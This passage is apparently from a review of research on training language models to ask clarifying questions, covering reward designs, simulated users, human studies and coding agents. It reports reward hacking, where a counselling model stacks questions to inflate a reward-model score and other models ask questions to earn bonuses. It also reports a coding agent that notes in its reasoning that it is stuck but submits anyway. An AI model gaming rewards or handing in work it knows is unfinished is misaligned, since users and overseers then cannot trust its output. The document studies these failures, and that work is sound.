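| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
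| Prompted to ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Imitation only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Answer score as the only reward | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer score and gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer score and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking, and the gain makes the questions more useful. Adding the gain to the bonus raised the score for answers that followed a question from 0.700 to 0.768. With a smaller model, the same score was close to zero without the gain.

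The full version still asks too often. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so an ask rate of 26.0% on the clear ones means about 60% of the model's clarifying questions are unnecessary. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B in the same way, it asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions but only 3.1% of clear ones, so about one in six of its clarifying questions was unnecessary. The method's effect varies a lot from model to model, and it doesn't always lead to over-asking.

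On two sets of ordinary factual questions that it hadn't trained on, the Qwen model asked clarifying questions about 5.6% of the first set and 9.4% of the second. Li and colleagues describe this as conservative. The second set comes from the same Google questions as AmbigQA, whose annotators found about half of them ambiguous, so 9.4% may be too low.

### Why a model shouldn't grade its own questions

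Li and colleagues also tried grading each question with the current version of the model instead of the frozen copy. The answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the ask rate on ambiguous requests fell from 87.3% to 23.3%. The average reward rose from 0.47 early in training to 0.53 near the end, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 with the frozen copy.

The standard changes as the model trains, so a question's gain can rise even when the question is no better. Suppose a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, a gain of 1.39. If the model later gives the right answer a probability of only 0.05 without the reply, and still 0.8 with it, the gain rises to 2.77 because the model has become worse at answering unaided. With a frozen copy of the model, the gain changes only if the conversation does.

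Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5 gave almost identical answer scores, 0.702 and 0.703, while 0.3 gave 0.795. The drop after removing the frozen copy is about twice as large as that gap, so chance is a less likely explanation for it. But Kong and colleagues grade questions with the model they are training and still report good results.

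### Four other ways to reward asking

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards the quality of a question, regardless of whether the task succeeds. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of dividing rewards between turns. The table compares these methods with InfoPO and the shopping game.

| Work | What earns the reward | What decides whether asking was right | What the researchers measured |
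|---|---|---|---|
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Correct format and a language model's rating of the question | Labels in synthetic conversations | Tasks completed, number of turns |
| Qian and colleagues | Progress in simulated environments | Each environment's rules | Task scores |
| Kong and colleagues | Task result and how much a reply changes the next action | No label; only the effect of the reply and the task result | Task scores |
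| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | Right answer, minus 0.1 per question | A program that knows the right item | Right answers, and whether the model asked the right number of questions |

Acikgoz and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,000 synthetic conversations about bookings and similar tasks, labeled to show which turns need clarification. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each question for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The share of tasks completed in a simulated test rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, suggesting that well-chosen questions can save time.

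However, DPO on similar conversations reached 45.7%, a difference well within the margin of error, so scoring each question separately added little or nothing. Acikgoz and colleagues also derived the training conversations from the same source as the test, which may have made the test easier.

Qian and colleagues built eight environments, including travel planning and guessing games, in which the model earns points as it makes progress. When they rewarded each turn only with the points it earned immediately, training soon collapsed. They attribute the collapse to sparse rewards, and their formula suggests how rewarding turns this way could penalize useful questions. Suppose a model asks two questions, which each earn 0, and then makes a booking, which earns 1. If the average conversation scores 0.5, each question gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, even though the booking depended on it.

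One solution, called reward-to-go, gives each turn a share of the points earned later. If the share shrinks by 10% with each turn back, the two questions get 0.81 and 0.9, both above average. But Qian and colleagues found that the method of scoring the whole conversation mattered more than the differences between turns, which suggests that finer-grained rewards are not always worth the effort. The models also needed initial training on example conversations, because without it they soon stopped improving.

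InfoPO, a method by Kong and colleagues, rewards a question based on how much the user's reply affects the model's next action. It calculates how likely the model would have been to take that action with and without the reply. If the user says "the 12th" and the model searches for flights on the 12th, the reply made that search more likely, so the question earns a reward. This requires neither labels nor a list of missing details. The method gives this reward more weight when all the conversations in a group have the same outcome, because the model then can't learn from comparing outcomes.

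Kong and colleagues report improvements of 14% to 16% over other group-relative methods on three benchmarks. They also prove that a model can't reliably find the user's meaning without a minimum total gain. With four equally likely meanings and no errors, the minimum is log 4, or about 1.39. Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee that the model finds the meaning, because a reply can change what a model does without making it better. For example, a question about a traveller's favourite colour could earn a reward if the model mentioned the colour in its next message.

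In the shopping game, the untrained model asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of those that needed one. It would have scored better by never asking. The table shows how often the trained versions asked exactly as many questions as the program that knew the right item.

| Training | Two questions needed | Three or more needed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
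| Imitation only | 89% | 67% | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 70% | 35% | 0.926 |
| BACE | 85% | 83% | 0.940 |

Khebour and Krishnaswamy show that a separate chooser can avoid the drift seen with GRPO, at least in this game. However, the chooser barely beats imitation and takes about five times as much computing time as GRPO. The game also makes it easy to decide whether to start asking, because the model sees a list with only one item whenever the request is clear, so the results are better evidence about when to stop asking than about when to start.

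### Questions that serve the reward

Any reward for questions can encourage a model to ask them just to earn the reward. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their method penalises unnecessary questions and that this could produce long or repetitive ones in other settings, but they don't show it happening. CIGAsk provides more direct evidence of bad questions, but there the failure rate among the model's clarifying questions roughly doubled when Li and colleagues removed a reward, the final bonus. The model sometimes restated the request or answered its own question without waiting for the user.

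A model may also find one question that earns a reward on almost any task. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains models to ask about software tasks, scores questions separately on non-redundancy, variety and whether the user can answer them, so that a reusable template can't earn the full reward.

The evidence on asking several questions in one turn comes mostly from general preference training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The model's reward kept rising, but its score on a separate counselling test peaked at 3.69 on a scale of 1 to 6, then fell to 3.39. Training had led the model to do things such as ask several questions at once and offer lists of options. When one person mentioned having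 ice cream with their wife, it asked what she had been like on their first date, and then whether they would rather talk about their family or something else.

Scoring several turns of conversation didn't stop stacked questions from appearing again. Baldo and colleagues got better results by having another language model regularly check the replies for bad habits and write a penalty for each. With these penalties, the counselling score stayed at about 3.84 late in training.

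DialogGRPO's "now" score creates a similar incentive, because a question earns more if it reveals two details than if it reveals one. Zhang, Bao and colleagues say the score encourages the model to pack several details into one question. The model doesn't seem to have done this much, since it recovered fewer than one detail per question on average. Combined questions also aren't always bad, as the earlier parking example shows.

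Penalties can also discourage good questions. One of Baldo and colleagues' penalties applies to replies that offer the user a choice between options. This penalty may suit a counsellor, but it would also penalise a general assistant for asking "Do you mean the tennis or the golf?" Baldo and colleagues didn't measure whether their penalties removed useful clarifying questions.

In the shopping game, the run that stopped asking second questions was penalized only 0.1 per question. The questions it skipped were still worth asking at that penalty, so a sensible penalty doesn't guarantee that training will produce the right balance. Khebour and Krishnaswamy didn't compare different penalties, so the result doesn't show that the penalty caused the change.

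### When nobody has listed the missing details

Some of these methods need a list of possible meanings only during training. DialogGRPO can ask about new requests without one, and its partial success on AmbigQA shows that it learned more than the contents of its training lists. BACE also needs a list when someone uses it. To apply it to an open-ended request, a developer would first need another model to propose the possible meanings, and BACE would not consider any that the other model missed.

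A training list also determines which questions count as useful. The list for the Palo Alto dinner doesn't mention allergies, for example. If the model asked whether any guests had them, the simulated user would reply with something like "no particular preference", and DialogGRPO would count the question as useless, even though a real host might be glad of the reminder. With enough examples like this, the model could learn not to ask about things that careful users rarely mention but would care about if asked.

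CIGAsk has a similar limit. It uses a stored answer to define what counts as helpful, which suits company accounts better than requests for advice. InfoPO is less restrictive. It could reward the question about allergies if the reply changed the model's next action, but only if the simulated user had something to say about them.

Li and colleagues suggest replacing the ambiguity labels with an estimate based on how much a model's sampled answers vary, which would let developers use unlabelled requests. But answers also vary when a model doesn't know the facts, so using the estimate could reward the model for asking the user about things that only a better search would settle.

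## Simulated users and how well the training carries over to people

Training a model to ask good questions takes more conversations than people could easily provide. Pranav M R and colleagues used about 150,000 simulated conversations to train a model to ask about missing details in image requests. When they later tested the model with people, the median conversation took seven minutes. At that speed, holding the training conversations with people would have taken nearly 18,000 hours and cost over $200,000 at the study's rate of pay.

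Researchers use simulated users to train models to ask clarifying questions. If a simulated user says too much, the model doesn't need to ask questions, and if the user says too little, the model isn't rewarded for asking good ones.

### What a simulated user may say

Pranav M R and colleagues give their simulated user a full description of the image it wants, along with these rules:

- Answer only what the model asked, truthfully, in one or two short sentences.
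- Never volunteer other details.
- If a question covers several specific things, answer only the most relevant one.
- If a question isn't about anything specific, say "Ask me about one specific thing."
- If the description doesn't contain the answer, say you have no preference.

Other simulated users follow similar rules. The simulated user in VagueBench, by Zhang and colleagues, reveals a missing detail only if the question asks about it, and gives an uninformative reply to irrelevant or repeated questions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user gets the original question, its intended meaning and some background. It answers in one sentence and dismisses any question that the background can't answer.

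Language models don't always follow such rules. Suppose a simulated user wants to know who won the women's singles at this year's US Open tennis tournament, and the model asks, "Do you mean the tennis or the golf?"

| Kind of reply | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | "The tennis." | The question gets credit for settling the sport. The model still has to find out which tennis tournament the user means. |
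| Leaking | "The one Elena Rybakina won." | The model can repeat the name, so even a pointless question could earn full marks. |
| Over-helpful | "The women's singles in tennis, this year." | The question gets credit for details it didn't ask about, so the model has less reason to learn to ask about them. |
| Too strict | "That is irrelevant." | A useful question earns nothing, so training discourages it. |

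Su and Healey's simulated user is too strict because it accepts only questions like the one in the dataset. Its prompt also contains the final answer, which it doesn't need to reply. Leaving the answer out makes the simulated user less likely to reveal it, although the model playing the user may know the answer anyway. With images, this risk is harder to avoid because a full description of what the user wants is also the right answer.

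### Recovering the missing details of an image

In a study published in October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues measured exactly how much a model learns from its questions. They built the training requests from an existing dataset of long, human-written descriptions of photographs.

1. A language model splits a description into single facts, each with a yes/no check such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
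2. A program hides between 1 and 15 of the facts, choosing important ones more often.
3. A language model rewrites the remaining facts as a short request.
4. The model in training questions the simulated user and then writes a full description of the image.
5. A judge, also a language model, checks which of the hidden facts appear in that description.

The reward is the share of hidden facts that the model recovers. One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight facts, including that the sign shows a black horse and buggy. A final description with six of these facts would earn 0.75.

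The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model trained on 290 images and tested on 78 others. The training was group-relative, with 32 conversations per request. A fact the model can easily guess, such as a blue sky, makes little difference to the relative scores, so most of the credit goes to questions that uncover facts the other conversations missed.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version of the model with a patient user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient user, who could stop at any point. If the model could ask up to *B* questions, the probability that the impatient user had stopped by question *b* was

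(b/B)^1.5

With eight questions available, this user has a 35% chance of stopping by the fourth, and answers about two-thirds of the questions on average.

The table shows the share of hidden facts each version recovered in tests with the patient user.

| | Untrained | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden fact | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

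Asking questions added about 13 percentage points for the untrained model and 65 for the version trained with the patient user. That version was no better than the untrained model at guessing without questions, so almost all of its improvement came from the conversation.

Training with an impatient user didn't make the model better at handling impatient users than training with a patient one. When the test user could stop early, the version trained with the patient user recovered 69.1% of the facts, and the version trained with the impatient user recovered 65.9%.

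The researchers also let the models decide when to stop, with a limit of two questions per hidden fact. The trained models asked too few questions. With a patient user, the patient-trained version asked an average of 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden facts, and the impatient-trained version asked 4.8 fewer. The share of facts recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the version and the user. This is probably because the model didn't choose when to stop during training, so the reward could improve its questions but not its decisions about whether to ask another.

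An audit of 667 simulated-user replies to the patient-trained version checked whether the model had learned to exploit the simulated user. Only 1% of the revealed facts were ones the model hadn't asked about at all. But 31% of the replies revealed two or more hidden facts, although the simulated user was supposed to give one at a time. Most of the facts were revealed by questions about a topic, such as the background, rather than a specific property, such as its colour. The model was therefore mostly earning its reward by asking, but the simulated user revealed more in reply to broad questions than its rules allowed.

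### The same model with people

In the preregistered test, 76 people completed 456 rounds, half with the trained model and half with the untrained one. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered the model's questions one at a time. They could stop at any point, with a limit of 15 questions. An image generator then produced a picture from the model's final description.

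| Average per round | Untrained | Trained with patient user |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity, final text to reference text | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, generated image to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The similarity scores compare numerical representations of the texts or images, and a score of 1 means the two match. The gain is the improvement over the person's first request. With the trained model, people got closer to the target while answering fewer questions.

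After adjusting for the number of questions, the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. The trained model asked fewer yes/no questions and more that began with phrases like "What specific details should be included". The rounds were shorter because people answered fewer questions. Rounds with the same number of questions took about the same time with either model.

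People may have stopped sooner with the trained model because they felt they had told it enough, as Pranav M R and colleagues suggest, or because the long questions tired them. The better results make the first explanation more plausible, but nobody asked the participants why they stopped.

The test also can't show whether the trained model can judge when to ask. The model asked a question every turn until the person stopped it or reached the limit, so it never had to decide whether a question was worth the interruption.

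The study tested only one small model on one task, and compared it with its own untrained version, not with a model taught to ask questions in another way. People could also see the target photograph throughout, so when the model asked what was in the background, they only had to look and describe it. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card has no such photograph, and may not have thought about the background at all. The study measured how similar the result was to the target, not whether people liked it, so it's hard to say how much a gain of 0.016 would matter to them.

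### How real users differ

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The same agent served them all. The table compares people with GPT-4o playing the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
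|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also cooperated more. A typical person might begin with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated user would often give a full name, email address and order number at once. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. This comparison may understate the difference, because the people were playing customers from written instructions that told them what to want.

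Other comparisons also find simulated users too polite. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' messages contained polite phrases, compared with 19.9% of people's. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which collected 909 conversations from 107 people doing maths tutoring or writing tasks, found simulated users both too polite and too wordy.

A simulated user's politeness probably does little harm to training, but giving every detail at the start does more harm because it leaves the model with nothing to ask. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) finds that real users reveal 56% of what they want in their first message, while language models prompted to act as users reveal much more. Models fine-tuned to imitate users often reveal too little. In most cases, between 18.6% and 50.5% of their messages revealed nothing about the task, compared with 6.9%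 of real users' messages.

Real users are also less patient than simulated ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time and real ones 45%. Training with customers who never leave does little to discourage a model from asking tedious questions. Pranav M R and colleagues added a random stopping point, but this only partly solves the problem, because their impatient simulated user was as likely to leave after a good question as after a bad one. They suggest making patience depend on how much important information is still missing.

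Simulated users often know more than the people they represent. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that were told to answer like ten- or eleven-year-old pupils. The models answered about 96% to 98% of questions correctly, while real pupils answered 68.7% correctly. A simulated user like this could answer a technical question that would confuse the real user.

Extra knowledge can also change how a simulated user reacts to mistakes. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared people's replies in 1,777 real conversations with simulated replies at the same points. People objected after 20.5% of the messages in which the assistant challenged their view and 8.2% of those in which it agreed. A simulated user based on GPT-6 Luna objected 27.1% of the time in both cases. Whether it objected depended more on whether the assistant was wrong. In one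 case, a person argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The person then repeated the argument, but the simulated user, which was supposed to play someone who believed the argument, corrected it.

This wasn't true of every simulated user. Two based on Claude models responded to disagreement much as people did, but one objected after half of the challenges. If a simulated user notices errors that a real user would miss, it will correct more of a model's wrong assumptions than a real user would, which makes guessing look safer than it is.

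Few studies measure how often people contradict themselves, so their consistency is harder to compare with that of simulated users. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) includes six kinds of simulated user, among them one who contradicts earlier replies, one who gives wrong facts and one who refuses to clarify. It tests whether a model can cope with such users, but doesn't measure how common they are.

Better instructions may not be enough to make simulated users realistic. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulated user's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models aren't necessarily more realistic either. On the same benchmark, *OdysSim* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the least realistic users, while a model with 8 billion parameters trained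 on human behaviour reacted to the agent almost as people did.

### From one simulated user to another

A model that has learned to ask good questions should do well with a simulated user it wasn't trained with, but its performance should fall if it has only learned the habits of the one used in training.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) gives an example of the second case, an agent trained with a simulated user that gave almost the same replies every time. The training reward stayed high, but the agent got worse when GPT-4.1 played the user. An agent trained with a more varied user received less reward during training but did better with GPT-4.1 in the end.

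Training agents with users who leave out details can help too. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained with users who gave every detail lost about 11 percentage points when users left some out. Of two agents trained with users who left details out, the smaller did as well with users who gave every detail as an agent trained with such users from the start. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents averaged 29.5 after training with a model built to simulate users, compared with 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5. The improvement held with all nine simulated users in the test.

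Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested their assistants with both simulated users and people. They trained copies of a small Qwen model, changing only the simulated user each copy trained with. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots. Language models scored the conversations out of 100.

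| Assistant | Tested with role-playing user | Tested with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points with that user and 12 with the fine-tuned one. But when 283 people compared assistants side by side on writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user 58.1% of the time.

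The 12-point gain with an unfamiliar simulated user therefore brought no measurable benefit to people. The same language models judged both the training conversations and this test, so the assistant may have adapted to those judges as well as to the simulated user. Good results with several simulated users are useful evidence, but they can't replace a test with people.

### Do models learn to question people?

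Suh and colleagues' results support the objection that models learn to question a simulator rather than a person. But Pranav M R and colleagues also trained with a role-playing user, and their model helped people. CollabLLM did too, making people more satisfied with their writing and faster at finishing it. Evidently, training with an unrealistic user sometimes carries over to people.

The reward may explain part of the difference. Suh and colleagues rewarded general quality as judged by language models, and an assistant can raise that score with longer or more polished replies. In the image study, the model had to recover specific facts and could guess only about one in seven without asking. The simulated user also didn't need a realistic personality, because both it and the participants were describing an image in front of them. No experiment has varied the reward and the simulated user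 separately, so this explanation is still a guess.

The benefit to people was also much smaller than the simulation suggested. In both tests, the image study measured how much closer the final text came to the full reference description. Training added about 0.16 to this gain with the patient simulated user, but only 0.017 with people, or 0.034 after adjusting for the image and the number of questions they answered. Some of the difference is because people answered only about three questions per round, while the patient simulated user answered more than eight on average. People's first requests also had no length limit and were typically 74 words long, so the model may have had less to find out.

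On this evidence, the objection is a good reason to distrust the size of improvements measured in simulation, but not to reject the method. Training with simulated users is best supported when people know the answers to the model's questions and a program can check whether the model found out what they wanted, but many everyday requests meet neither condition.

### People who don't yet know what they want

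Nearly all of these simulated users start with a fully formed goal. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies people who work out what they want during the conversation. Someone who asks for an essay in a "unique tone" may be unable to answer "What type of unique tone do you want?" but may recognise the right tone, or rule out a wrong one, when they see a draft.

Their simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from general to specific. One tree might start with a poem that includes an animal, then narrow this to a pet, and then to a cat. At first the user can express only the general wish. They discover a more specific one when the model asks about it directly or shows something that fits it. The question "What type of pet?" gets a vague reply, while a draft about a cat lets the user realise they wanted a cat. Options that come close can also help by gradually narrowing the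 choice. The model earns 1 point for each wish the user discovers, minus a penalty for long replies.

When Kim and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to help users discover their wishes, it mostly asked questions they couldn't answer. On drawing tasks, the prompt lowered its discovery score from 45.6 to 40.0 out of 100. CollabLLM, which had learned to ask clarifying questions, scored 43.0, and the best version trained with the new reward scored 51.6. On story requests, a similarly trained Qwen model learned to offer several options when the user was vague. The trained models kept their lead when GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user.

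The simulated user's rules make open questions fail, so these scores don't prove that such questions fail with real people. Kim and colleagues therefore had 75 people write stories, poems or essays with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one prompted to explore. With about 25 people per model, the gap between the trained and untrained models amounts to one person. Participants took no longer with the trained model than with the others, but some found its options overwhelming or too alike.

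The conversations did support one of the simulator's assumptions, that wishes become more specific but rarely reverse. Only four of the 75 people clearly changed their minds about something they had wanted. But participants chose a topic from a list and had no personal stake in the result, so people planning a real wedding or kitchen might change their minds more often.

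## Asking and assuming in coding agents

In most of the experiments so far, a model asks a question or two and then writes one answer. A coding agent may instead work for hours, building on its early assumptions, before anyone looks at the result. The chance of a mistake grows with each assumption. An agent that makes five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being right, gets all five right only 59% of the time.

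The user may be asleep or in a meeting when a coding agent asks a question, so one that takes ten seconds to answer can hold up the work until morning. But the agent can often find the answer itself, because the project's files contain much of what the user left out of the request.

Suppose the owner of a website asks an agent to write a program that deletes inactive accounts every night.

| Missing detail | What the agent should do | Why |
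|---|---|---|
| How the database records a user's last login | Look it up | The code that handles logins shows it |
| What time the program runs | Assume 3 a.m. and say so | Few owners would mind, and it takes seconds to change |
| How many months without a login make an account inactive | Ask | Owners would choose different numbers, and a wrong guess deletes customers' data |

Before asking, the agent should also check whether the site's privacy policy gives the number of months. If it still has to ask, it can write the whole program while it waits, with the number of months as a setting, and leave the program switched off until the owner answers.

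### Questions first, coding afterwards

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents find out what a client wants. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelancing site. Each client had paid at least $4,000 for the job. Every task starts with an incomplete request for new software.

1. The agent reads the supplied files and questions a simulated client, which has the complete requirements. It can ask as many questions as it likes.
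2. Another model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it, and sends back any that are wrong, incomplete or go beyond the question.
3. The agent decides when it has asked enough. After that, it can't contact the client.
4. One copy of the agent writes the software, which passes only if it meets every requirement in the tests.
5. A second copy answers questions about what the client wants, 512 in all. Keeping the copies separate stops these questions from giving hints to the one writing the software.

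The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models passed with different amounts of information.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions first, then coding | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements given at the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking helped Luna a lot, but it still failed 51 tasks. Its pass rate when given all the requirements suggests that it failed about half of them because it lacked or misunderstood information, and that the rest were too hard for it anyway.

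GPT-6 Astra led the nine models with 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. The margin of error is about nine points either way, so the order of these three is uncertain. Li and colleagues gave the complete requirements only to Luna and Flash, so the results don't show how many of Astra's 33 failures better questions would have prevented.

The agents soon stopped asking questions. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents worked out many of the others from partial replies and the supplied files, and Luna's software met 83% of all the requirements. But each task has about five requirements and an agent must meet all of them to pass, so Luna passed only 49% of the tasks.

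Misunderstanding the client's replies was a smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the models later described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time, although some also gave incomplete descriptions.

The prompt told the agents to clarify important details, so these results measure how well they ask when told to, not whether they would ask unprompted. The simulated client was also available throughout the questioning and answered from a complete list of requirements, which few real clients have.

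Li and colleagues also tried letting the agents ask questions while they were coding. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%, even though asking while coding lets an agent raise problems it didn't foresee. The agents also understood the requirements less well. Luna's score on the separate questions fell from 72% to 59%.

Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused new information with their own earlier assumptions. Alternatively, an agent with a separate stage for questions may simply ask more of them. Asking during the work was still much better than not asking at all, which gave Luna a pass rate of 6%.

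### Do coding agents ask unprompted?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Most are bug reports or similar requests, and tests check whether an agent has solved them. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each issue, leaving out details such as code snippets and error messages. The agents received either the full issue or the short one.

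A mild prompt told the agents they could ask questions if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often they asked.

| Model | Mild prompt: short issues | Mild prompt: full issues | Strong prompt: short issues | Strong prompt: full issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
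| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt mentioned asking, so even the rates under the mild prompt overstate how often they would ask by default. Llama asked about full issues as often as short ones, so its questions give no evidence that it noticed what was missing. Sonnet 4 was much more selective, especially under the strong prompt. These figures cover only an agent's first three turns, so they leave out any questions an agent asked later, after reading the code.

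In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. All six models solved significantly more of the short issues than they did without asking. Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many as it did with the full issues, while Llama solved 54% as many. The Claude Sonnet models typically explored the code before asking, and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen asked about 50% more questions than Sonnet 4 but learned hardly any more from them.

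These models are now old. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 150 programming tasks and 150 database queries. Each task has three to five gaps that an agent can't fill by searching or guessing. One query, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor race without saying what counts as quick. The agents had a tool for asking a simulated person, who gave useful replies only to questions about a gap.

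The table shows the share of gaps each model asked about and the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Queries: gaps asked about | Queries: solved when able to ask | Queries: solved with all details | Programming: gaps asked about | Programming: solved when able to ask | Programming: solved with all details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 14.0% | 5.3% | 86.0% | 23.5% | 2.0% | 67.3% |
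| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 17.3% | 86.0% | 27.0% | 1.3% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.3% | 88.7% | 36.2% | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 39.3% | 90.7% | 34.6% | 9.4% | 69.1% |

The success rates are low partly because an agent has to fill every gap. If a task has four gaps and the agent has a 61% chance of asking about each, it asks about all four in 14% of attempts.

As in chat, coding agents didn't always ask a question when they noticed a problem. In 45% of one group of Opus's failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

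These results make guessing look worse than it is in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents solved at most 5% of the time without asking. Most real projects also have gaps that a sensible guess would fill.

*Ask or Assume?* (2026), by Nicholas Edwards and Sebastian Schuster, tests a system in which one agent watches for missing information while another reads and edits the code. On shortened issues from SWE-Bench Verified, the pair solved 69.4% using Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. A blog post about the study, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives 54.8% for an agent that couldn't ask and 70.4% for one with the full issues, so asking let the pair recover nearly all of the loss.

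According to the same post, the pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three each time, or about 2.1 per task across all tasks. When both agents used Kimi K2.6 instead, they asked on 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.7 questions per task, but both pairs solved 69.4% of the tasks.

The 54.8% reached without any questions may be partly due to memorisation. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-Bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems, and an agent that remembers a fix doesn't need the missing details. Questions may therefore help more on code the model hasn't seen.

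A second agent may still miss important questions. *CONTRA* (2026) instead generates a wide range of possible questions and filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it struck a better balance than *Ask or Assume?* between finding necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for all four models tested.

### How much a late answer is worth

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps an agent, separately from the agent's ability to ask for it. They removed a detail from each task, then gave the agent that detail at a fixed point in the work. The table shows how often agents solved coding tasks in at least one of three attempts. The percentages at the top show when the agent received the detail, as a share of the steps it normally needed with full instructions.

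| What was missing | Never given | Given at 10% | Given at 50% | Given at 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| An input, such as which data to use | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| A constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74%→68% | 81% |

The arrow in the last row marks a fall from 74% when the constraint arrived at the 70% point to 68% when it arrived at the 90% point.

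In the coding tasks, early answers helped most, but even an answer near the end was better than none, perhaps because an agent can still edit code it has already written. According to the study's summary, answers after the halfway point leave agents worse off than if they had never asked. That was true of some shorter tasks with other tools, but not of the coding tasks. In those shorter tasks, agents given a missing input 90% of the way through succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% without it. There were only 18 coding tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

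Late answers also waste work. On the coding tasks, when the answer came at 10%, the agent took an average of 0.7 steps that it wouldn't have taken with full instructions. That average rose to 10.4 when the answer came at 90%.

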